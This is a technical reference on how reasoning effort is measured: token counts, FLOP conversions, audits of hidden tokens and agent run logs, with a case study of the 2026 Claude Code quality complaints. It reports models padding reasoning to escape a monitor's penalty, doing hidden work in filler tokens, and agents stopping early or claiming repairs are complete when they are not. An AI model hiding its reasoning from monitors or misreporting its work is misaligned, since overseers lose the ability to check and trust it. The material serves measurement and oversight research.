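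A reward can also encourage longer reasoning by accident. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether the open model Qwen3-235B would learn to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another. They gave it two school mathematics questions at a time, scored only the second, and subtracted from that score the share of its total reasoning that it spent on the second question.

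The model could keep the penalty low more easily by writing more on the first question. With 200 tokens on each question, the penalty is 0.5, but with 1,800 on the first and 200 on the second, it falls to 0.1. Once a monitor was also checking the reasoning, the model did this, padding its answer to the first question. When Baherwani and colleagues deleted the padded reasoning, accuracy on the second question did not fall, but it did fall when they deleted the reasoning about the second question. Deleting text and checking whether the answer gets worse directly tests whether tokens contribute, but customers of closed models usually lack the control over the model's context that this requires.

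### Why token counts do not compare across models

Boppana and colleagues also ran smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the easy questions. The probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model remembers, so 1,000 tokens can be mostly reasoning in the small model and mostly display in the large one.

Models also differ in how many words they use for the same step. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CogniLoad, a set of artificial puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, gives a series of rules that change their attributes (for example, anyone wearing a red hat now likes jazz), and ends with a question about one of them. A program generates the puzzles, so it can count the conditions a solver has to check and the updates that affect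 the person in question. The total is the puzzle's workload, W. Dividing the number of tokens a model produced, T, by W gives its tokens per unit of work.

Across 25 models, the average ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit, a ninefold spread that had little to do with model size. Different ways of splitting text into tokens don't explain such gaps, because the models' efficiency rankings hardly changed when the team counted characters instead.

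Even within one model, a token does not stand for a fixed amount of work. Average length breaks down exactly as

E[T] = E[W] × V × κ

where E[T] is the average number of tokens, E[W] the average workload, V the average number of tokens per unit of work, and κ a correction for how V changes with the size of the puzzle. If a model spent the same number of tokens on every unit, κ would be 1. It was between 0.24 and 0.60 for all 25 models, so every one of them used fewer tokens per unit on larger puzzles. A puzzle with twice the workload therefore drew less than twice the reasoning, and an evaluator who expected a proportional increase would wrongly suspect the model of slacking.

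OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% and 75% of the puzzles, using 6,232 and 14,416 tokens on average. Their scores were similar partly because of the token limit the testers set. Gemini ran out of its 32,768-token budget on 23% of the puzzles, but when it finished, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini.

Kaiser and colleagues then took the 12 models whose full reasoning they could read and measured the share of the text that referred to the puzzle's people and attributes without repeating itself or copying the question. That share ranged from 5% to 54%. The model with the lowest share, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote 14,690 tokens per puzzle and solved 19% of the puzzles.

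Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) went further and measured how models organise their reasoning. On 21 kinds of grid puzzle, they broke the text into separate claims, such as "this cell must be a 9", checked the claims against the puzzle, and drew a link from each claim to the ones that followed from it. They scored the resulting network with

η = (log n − H) / (log n − log m)

where n is the number of claims in the reasoning, m is the smallest number that would state the solution, and H measures how widely the argument spreads across the claims. The score is 0 if the argument spreads evenly over everything the model wrote, and it rises as the argument concentrates on fewer claims.

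This score rose with the share of claims that were correct but had no significant correlation with token count. Longer reasoning mostly came with more checking of results the model had already reached. The lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that length and structure are unrelated, and another language model drew many of the links, which adds noise. But puzzle scores didn't rise with token count either among three of the models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both solved 43.8% of the puzzles, using about 23,000 and 36,300 tokens respectively. GPT-5 solved 54.3% with about 12,900.

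### What models solve without writing anything

A model does work even when its token count is zero, because it processes the whole question through all its layers before it writes its first token. For some problems, that processing is enough to find the answer.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy problems, most of them from school mathematics competitions. One problem asked how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). To keep the models from writing out any working, Greenblatt told them to reply with only a number and, where the interface allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:". Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right this way, against 90.6% when it could use 12,000 reasoning tokens. A log of the first run would contain hundreds of correct answers with no reasoning tokens.

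The range of problems that models can solve without written working has grown quickly. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. Those two figures are less certain than the others in the study because the testers couldn't set the start of these models' replies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar jump. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

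*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) traces this ability to better base models (models before reasoning training) and to some changes in architecture. If this is right, evaluators will learn less from a low token count with each generation of models, even if nobody trains a model to conceal anything.

### Filler tokens

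Researchers can also give a model extra tokens by putting meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them. If accuracy rises, the model has benefited from the extra tokens for some reason other than their content.

According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the early models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. Claude 3 Opus was the first model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain. Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. Repeating the question five times also gave 51%.

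Baherwani and colleagues then tested 13 models, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100, on nested arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Arithmetic: filler | Multiplication: no filler | Multiplication: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
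| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

The gains from filler are uneven, and it can lower a model's score. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised the same model's score to 68.3%. The effect also depends on the type of filler and on the prompt. Random digits made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples, but better when it contained ten.

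Findings also differ on which models benefit. Greenblatt saw clear gains mainly in stronger models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on general-knowledge and science questions in much smaller open models, and the smaller of these tended to gain more. But more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt three of the four models in that comparison. The tests used different tasks and kinds of filler, so the results may not conflict, but they can't be used to predict how a new model would respond.

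A higher score alone doesn't prove that the model used the filler to work on the problem, because the extra text might just change how the model approaches the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B still gained on multiplication without worked examples when they prevented the filler positions from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. Those positions could not have been working on the question, so the gain must have come from some other effect of the filler.

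In other cases, the model does do hidden work. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short problems with known intermediate values. Adding filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" To see what happened at the filler positions, the researchers translated the model's activations at those positions into the tokens that the activations most resembled.

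One type of question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number typically appeared in the activations over the first few dots, the second over later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, the activations usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

Brauer and colleagues then checked that the model relied on these values. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. A change in the prompt's tone could not have raised that specific wrong answer.

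Kimi K2.5, when shown examples and told not to reason in words, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%. The dots and the numbers would have the same token count, and a person reading the log would see no reasoning in either.

A model's layers limit what it can do this way. At any position, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed there and at earlier positions. Filler adds positions where the model can compute in parallel, but it does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Writing down an intermediate result does lengthen it, because the model reads the result back in at the first layer and continues from there. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this limit as the length of the longest path of computation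 that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as written reasoning.

Filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 far less on the competition problems than written reasoning did, which is consistent with this limit. A near-zero token count is therefore still informative on a task that needs a long chain of dependent steps, if the evaluator knows that the model cannot solve it without writing out the steps.

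### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing token counts is defensible when there are many runs with the same model, task and settings. A ninefold spread between models is far too large to correct for, and a new version of a model counts as a different model because its training may have changed. The task has to be the same problem, not just the same kind of problem, because tokens per unit of work change with the problem's size. The settings include the effort level, the token budget and the tools. Arthur needed 19 runs before the estimates settled.

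For the billing repair from the beginning of this reference, an evaluator might run the model 40 times at one effort setting, counting runs that hit the token limit separately. Another batch would show how often the model can make the repair with reasoning switched off. A run of 900 tokens where most use 4,000 is unremarkable if the model usually succeeds without reasoning. If it almost never does, the evaluator can investigate the short run by comparing how often short and long runs succeed. If short runs succeed just as often, the other 3,100 tokens probably contributed little, but if they fail more often, the model may have stopped too soon.

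## Converting tokens into inference compute

A large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one, which is partly why token counts are not comparable across models. Researchers can correct for this difference by converting tokens into inference compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

### The standard estimate

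Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass comes from applying the model's weights. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total. That is two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, so a model with N weights (parameters) needs about 2N FLOP per token.

The rest comes mainly from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Its cost grows with the context, meaning all the text the model is working from. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the total for one token as

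C ≈ 2N + 2LTd

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the context, and d is the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. The factor of 2 in the attention term suits the average token, which has only half of the text before it. For a token at the end of the context, *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives 4LTd.

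In the standard design, N is about 12Ld², so the second term (attention) is about T/(12d) times the first (the weights). Attention adds little compute on short texts and doubles the total once the context is 12 times the width. Meta's open model Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, so it reaches that point at about 197,000 tokens. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that reading a million tokens with this model takes 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP for the weights and 4.1 × 10^18 for attention, about five times as much.

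### A worked example

Suppose a model applies 40 billion parameters to each token, which takes 8 × 10^10 FLOP. A run of 20,000 tokens, including the prompt, reasoning and answer, then takes 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and eight parallel attempts take eight times that. An agent can use far more because each call to the model includes the history of the run so far. If it makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each, it processes 50 million tokens, and applying the parameters takes at most 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

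The table adds the cost of attention, assuming that the model has 50 layers and a width of 8,192.

| Run | Weights only (FLOP) | With attention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 20,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^15 |
| Eight parallel attempts | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| Agent, 50 million tokens, nothing cached | 4.0 × 10^18 | 8.1 × 10^18 |
| Agent, 50 million tokens, 95% cached | 2.0 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^17 |

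Attention adds about a fifth to the compute for the short run but doubles it for the uncached agent. Although both agents process the same number of tokens, the uncached one needs more than 13 times as much arithmetic as the cached one.

### What the formula leaves out

The difference between the two agents comes from caching. Once a model has processed a passage, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them when the next call begins with the same passage. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) explains that the model processes the prompt once, and each new token then needs only its own pass through the weights and its attention to the stored text. Multiplying the total number of input tokens by 2N can therefore greatly overestimate the compute used by an agent, whose input is mostly repeated text.

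Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can also make an estimate too high. The model's layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The formula should include only the active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active, so using the total would overstate the compute for its weights by a factor of about 18.

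Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that pass a statistical test. The test ensures that the output has the same probabilities as it would without the small model. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) calculated that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses and the small one drafts five at a time, text comes out 3.69 times as fast but takes 1.63 times as many operations. The extra operations come from rejected guesses, which still have to be drafted and checked (*Only Accepted Tokens Count*, 2026). These guesses don't appear in the text or the token count that the customer sees.

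Discarded attempts are just as hard to see. A provider can run eight attempts in parallel and return only the best one. An estimate based on that answer would be about an eighth of the compute actually used. The other seven attempts may still have improved the final answer by giving the provider more to choose from.

Lowering numerical precision doesn't change the FLOP count, but it can change a run's price, speed and quality. For example, a provider can store weights as 8-bit numbers where the original model used 16-bit ones. This halves the weight data the chip has to read, but can make the results less accurate.

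### Why FLOP cannot show useful work

In a standard model, the compute needed for a token depends on the size of the model and the length of the text before it, not on the token's content. In the same position, a comma takes as much arithmetic as a token in the decisive step of a proof, and a sentence that repeats a settled answer takes as much as an equally long one that changes it. FLOP counts therefore measure how much computation the model did, but not how much of it was useful.

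In the filler experiments, Kimi K2.5 gained more from counting to 25 than from writing 25 dots, although the two took nearly the same amount of computation.

For a single model working with contexts of similar length, converting tokens to FLOP adds no information. Suppose the billing repair ran on the model with 40 billion active parameters. The short run of 900 tokens would take 7.2 × 10^13 FLOP, and a typical run of 4,000 tokens 3.2 × 10^14. The ratio between the runs is the same as it was in tokens, with the same possible explanations.

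Speculative decoding slightly complicates the conversion from tokens to compute, because text that the small draft model predicts badly takes more operations. But those extra operations reflect disagreement between the two models, which can be as high for an unusual name as for a crucial step.

Some newer designs vary the computation per token on purpose. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, as *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) explains, so the formula must count those weights once per loop. In the Ouro family of looped models, a small learned component estimates after each loop whether the token needs another, so easy tokens can skip the remaining loops. Other looped models, such as Nanbeige-4.2-3B, have no such component. The paper reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B's score fell to zero when it was made to stop after the first of its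 two loops.

There are several ways to set how much computation each token gets. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) studies models that set the amount separately for every token. Mixture-of-Depths designs instead select a fixed number of tokens for extra processing, which keeps the total computation per block of layers exact, according to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026). The person running the Huginn model chooses its number of loops.

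An evaluator could learn more about a model like Ouro from FLOP than from token counts, because two runs of 1,000 tokens could use different numbers of loops. The evaluator would need a record of how many loops each token went through, which normally only the model's operator can keep. Even with that record, the evaluator could tell only that the model had allocated more computation to a run. To find out whether the extra loops helped, they would have to run the model again with fewer.

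### What FLOP add to token counts

Converting tokens into compute mainly helps when comparing models of different sizes. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* includes a competition problem about the number of apples on six trees. A version of DeepSeek-R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, and GPT-OSS-120B used 268. Both can reach the right answer, 220.

DeepSeek-R1 used about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-OSS-120B, and it has about 37 billion active parameters, compared with about 5.1 billion. Excluding attention, its reasoning took roughly 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP, against 2.7 × 10^12 for GPT-OSS-120B, or about 84 times as much computation. This ratio is a much better estimate of the difference in resources than the token ratio, but it does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 applied 84 times as much of its ability.

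FLOP also provide a common unit for adding up different kinds of work. An agent may read a long history, reason about it, and hand part of the job to a smaller model. Adding up the FLOP weights each token by the arithmetic it needed, whereas a token count treats a cached input token, a reasoning token and a token from the smaller model as equal.

Laws already set training thresholds in FLOP. Inference is harder to cover with one figure because a user might devote 1,000 times more compute to a hard mathematics problem than to a simpler one (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*).

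### Who holds the numbers

Anyone can apply the formula to an open model they run themselves. For a closed model, usually only the provider knows the number of active parameters, the precision, and how many attempts it discarded. Outsiders have the billed token counts, the price, and the response time.

Response time is a poor guide to FLOP because chips often spend longer reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token, for a simple case with one chip and a short context, as

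time = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is how many bytes the chip reads per second, b is the number of requests it serves together, and C is how many operations it performs per second. Take a 40-billion-parameter model with one byte per parameter, on a chip that reads 4 × 10^12 bytes and performs 10^15 operations a second. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.08. The chip can therefore serve up to 125 requests together without slowing down.

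Price is no better as a measure of inference compute. When 125 requests share the chip, each token uses 1/125 of the chip time it would use alone, but the same number of FLOP. The provider's cost per token therefore depends heavily on how busy the service is, and the listed price also includes a profit margin.

Customers often cannot check token counts against the text they receive. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini that lists 2,950 output tokens. Of these, 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could read only 11% of the output tokens they were billed for.

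Nous Research compared the length of the text models returned with the number of tokens billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for complete text. Google's Gemini models returned about one, which suggests the text was a condensed version of the reasoning. OpenAI's models and most of the Claude models returned about 0.3, and their visible text did not grow as the reasoning got longer, so customers were probably seeing only a summary.

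The separate counts of reasoning tokens were also unreliable. For some Claude models, the count covered only the rewritten reasoning, and for certain other models it exceeded the total number of output tokens. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on total billed output. These models date from 2025, but evaluators should still find out what each provider includes in its token counts before comparing them.

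Many customers reach models through gateways, companies that resell access to several providers, which adds another source of error. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) checks gateways by counting tokens locally and calculating the expected charge, pricing cached input separately. An audit cited in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial gateways' bills were off by as much as 62.8% and that some gateways had silently substituted a different model. Substitution would invalidate a FLOP estimate even if the token count were correct, because the estimate would use the wrong number of parameters.

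### Auditing hidden token counts

A provider that charges for text it doesn't show could overstate how much there was. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should establish both that the reported number of hidden tokens is plausible and that those tokens contributed to the answer. Most methods developed since then address only whether the number is plausible.

Wang and colleagues trained small language models to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. The versions built on Alibaba's Qwen models came within 33% of the true count for 87% to 88% of general questions, but only for 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Errors partly cancelled out over a whole set of questions, leaving totals off by about 5% to 17%, so the method is better suited to checking a large bill than a single run. It also depends on sample data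 from the provider, and it cannot distinguish a false count from an accurate count of an unusually long or short run, which is the kind of run someone studying effort would want to examine.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking samples of the hidden reasoning. The provider converts each piece of the reasoning into a numerical fingerprint and commits to the full set, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then opens a random sample to verify the token count, and small classifiers judge whether the sampled pieces fit the surrounding text and the answer.

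The CoIn audit detected up to 94.7% of cases with three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when 10% of tokens were fabricated. The classifier that compared reasoning with answers rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, although the audit checks further blocks before flagging a provider. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because genuine reasoning can stray from the answer or continue long after the model has reached one.

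Both methods rely on material the provider supplies. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them along with a third audit and concluded that such checks may discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate count.

The audit by Chen and colleagues looks for services that secretly make a model's answers longer. It can be run without the provider's help, but covers only visible text. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a change that should lengthen the answer. If the service is already lengthening its answers, the change adds much less length than it normally would. In tests on four open models, the average detection rate was 85.1%, with fewer than 2% false positives. The audit flagged seven of 15 commercial services. This suggests padding but doesn't prove it, since the researchers could not see what those services were doing internally.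 Such padding would mislead an evaluator even if the bill were accurate, because the model did spend computation on the extra tokens.

Stronger audits tie the token count to the computation. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and later asks the provider for a cryptographic proof of how it produced certain responses. The proofs can expose overbilling, a cheaper substitute model, or undisclosed use of 8-bit numbers.

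Because the auditor checks only a random sample, the extra work reduces the provider's throughput by about 1%. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has a 1% chance of detecting a dishonest response, about 3,000 checks would still give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. The approach works only if the provider takes part and cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's. It is much better at detecting repeated cheating than at verifying one particular run.

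*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system for auditing individual requests. Each company that passes a request on signs a record, and an auditor matches these records to the final bill. The provider supports its token counts with secure hardware or a proof that it can produce later. In tests with signed receipts alone, the system took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, excluding the model's running time. In a separate test, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted deceptions.

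TokenProv's receipts give separate token counts for newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. With those counts and the number of active parameters, an outsider could estimate the FLOP of a closed model's run much more accurately than from a total token count. The receipts would not show whether the reasoning affected the answer.

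## Tool calls and the record of an agent's work

An agent's run log includes every file read, test run and web search, so it shows more of the agent's work than a token count does. The operator can usually read the full log, even though providers hide most of the model's reasoning.

### What a run log contains

Claude Code stores a log of each session on the user's computer. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), the log holds every prompt, model response, block of reasoning and tool call. OpenAI's Codex CLI also keeps its logs locally, while ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor keep theirs in the cloud, where users cannot analyse them in the same way.

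The log of the failed billing repair might contain one search for the word "invoice", one read and one edit of the first file, and a final message in which the model reports that the repair is complete. A reader could easily see that the model never opened the second file and never ran a test. A program can extract the same facts from thousands of sessions and record them as numbers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
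|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Count the tool calls in a run | Loops and repeated searches raise it |
| Reads per edit | Divide file reads by file edits | Splitting one change into several edits lowers it |
| Edits to unread files | Find edits with no earlier read of the same file | The agent may have read the file through a shell command or a helper agent |
| Final check | Look for a relevant test after the last edit | A test can pass without exercising the change |
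| Early stops | Find runs that ended with work left to do | Searching for phrases also catches honest reports of a problem |
| Unsupported claims | Compare the final message with the actions | Someone has to decide what the message claims |

Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort settings, which is some reason to expect these measures to follow effort. But the right number of calls depends on the task. Correcting a spelling mistake may take one read and one edit, and an agent that read 20 files first would not do the job better.

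*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same software, uses labels that capture more than counts do. One label records the strongest check the agent ran, from relevant tests down to no check. Another records why the agent stopped, for instance after a successful check, without checking, or after dismissing a failure. If the agent dismissed a failure as older than its changes, a third label records whether it had tested the original code to find out.

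### The Claude Code complaint

The best-known use of run logs to measure effort began as a customer complaint. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who leads compiler engineers, filed a report on GitHub arguing that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Laurenzo and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running more than 50 agent sessions at once.

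The full analysis is in Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, from January 30 to April 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Laurenzo complained about, analysed the logs and wrote the text.

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Estimated length of a typical reasoning block |
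|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 2,200 characters (to February 8) |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 720 in late February, 560 in early March |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 600 (from March 12) |

Other measures moved in the same direction. The share of changes in which the model rewrote a whole file rose from 4.9% to 10%. Users interrupted the model 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the last.

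These figures are good evidence that the sessions changed, but weaker evidence that the model was trying less hard on comparable work, because the work was changing too. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The first period also had far fewer edits. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period.

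The ratio can change a lot from week to week without any known change to the product. It fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 a week later, a larger fall than the one from 6.6 to 2.0. The logs cover only the last few days of the week of January 26.

The measure of unread files counts an edit if the model had not read the file in its "recent tool history", so a file read much earlier in a long session can count as unread. Helper agents made 26% of the requests in March, and if the analysis did not connect their reading to the main agent's edits, it would have counted some edits as careless even though a helper had already read the file.

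### The stop alerts

The analysis also reports that a check for premature stopping produced no alerts before March 8 and 173 in the following 17 days. The check is a script Vanik wrote that runs whenever the model tries to end its turn. It searches the model's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "pre-existing". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the model to keep working.

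The rise from zero is of limited use as evidence. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the model had tried to stop, so the script was built around behaviour he had already noticed. The analysis calls the script "unnecessary during the good period", which suggests that it wasn't running then. If so, the earlier count was zero because nobody was counting alerts. The number of alerts also depends on the number of sessions, which had grown. The total is uncertain too, because the published categories add up to 149 alerts and the daily counts to 176.

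A phrase is also poor evidence of low effort. The phrase-search script raises an alert whenever the model describes a fault as pre-existing, even if the model has run the original code and confirmed that the fault was there. *FeatureArc*'s labels distinguish that case from an unsupported excuse.

### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code stopped writing the text of the model's reasoning to the logs. Each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a long string of characters that the provider uses to confirm that Claude wrote the block. *Thinking encryption*, documentation from Amazon's cloud service AWS, which also sells access to Claude, explains that the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Encryption roughly preserves the length of a text, so a longer signature indicates longer reasoning.

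Vanik's logs contained 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible text. The correlation between their lengths was 0.971, so signature length accounted for about 94% of the variation in text length. The analysis used this relationship to estimate the length of the hidden blocks.

This is a clever way to recover a proxy that a provider has removed. The trend it shows is probably real, but the absolute numbers are less certain. As Patrick McCanna notes in a blog post on these signatures, Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, so the estimates may describe the length of summaries. The estimates are also medians per block, so a model that split the same reasoning into more, shorter blocks would lower the median without reasoning any less. A turn with no reasoning would leave no block to measure.

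### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on April 6 and also posted his reply on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what users see, and he attributed the fall in reasoning length to two other changes. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its reasoning on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. On March 3, the default effort setting had dropped to medium.

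Later that day Cherny examined five sessions from another user, who had the effort setting on high throughout. He reported in a second reply that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. Users who tried this disagreed about whether it helped.

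Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied that to Axios in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). On April 23 it published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium on March 4, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
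- A change on March 26 was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

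### What the evidence establishes about the cause

The dates rule out much of the postmortem as an explanation for Laurenzo's data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| Week of February 16 | Reads per edit fall to 2.8, from 5.2 the week before |
| Late February | Estimated reasoning length is down by 67% |
| March 3 or 4 | Default effort falls to medium |
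| March 5 to 12 | Reasoning text disappears from the logs |
| March 8 to 25 | The stop script raises its alerts |
| March 26 | The bug begins to delete earlier reasoning |
| April 1 | Laurenzo's data end |
| April 16 | The length instruction takes effect |

Most of the fall in both reading and reasoning came before the default effort changed. That change may have contributed to the smaller decline in March, although vibecodehq quotes Laurenzo's reply that no combination of effort settings had altered the behaviour in the team's tests. The bug overlaps with only the last week of data and began after the last recorded stop alert. The length instruction came two weeks after the complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates of those causes do not closely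 match the timing of the symptoms.

Laurenzo originally linked the decline to the hiding of reasoning, but in the same analysis, the estimated length of a typical reasoning block was 560 characters just before the hiding began and 600 afterwards. This supports Cherny's statement that the change affected only the display.

The launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking fits the February timing best, and Cherny named adaptive thinking as a likely contributor, though the postmortem doesn't mention it. But the launch changed both the model and the way it reasons, and earlier sessions probably ran on the previous model, Opus 4.5. These effects cannot be separated from each other or from the change in workload using the logs.

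In *Claude Code EAP Report* (2026), Samuel Christie, another customer, compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 using logs of 2,837 tasks from December to mid-February. After the switch to Opus 4.6, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 8.9 to 12.9, and the share of calls spent on research rose from 28.3% to 35.1%. The model rewrote its own edits less often. It used reasoning on fewer tasks but reasoned for longer when it did. Laurenzo and Vanik saw less research after what was probably the same switch, which suggests that the workload may matter a lot. Christie's data also come from one person, and only 13 days of them involve the new model, so neither study shows what happened to customers in general.

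Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the length instruction. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Internal tests related to the default effort setting had found only slightly lower performance at medium. The company describes a clear mechanism for the bug but does not say how much harm it did. None of this was tested on Laurenzo's projects.

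Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code showed nothing unusual around the time of the complaint. Short benchmark tasks may miss damage that builds up over long sessions, but we would also expect a stable score if much of the change came from the workload. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic or Laurenzo could have run the same tasks many times from saved copies of the code, changing only the model, the adaptive thinking or the effort setting.

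### Why more calls need not mean more effort

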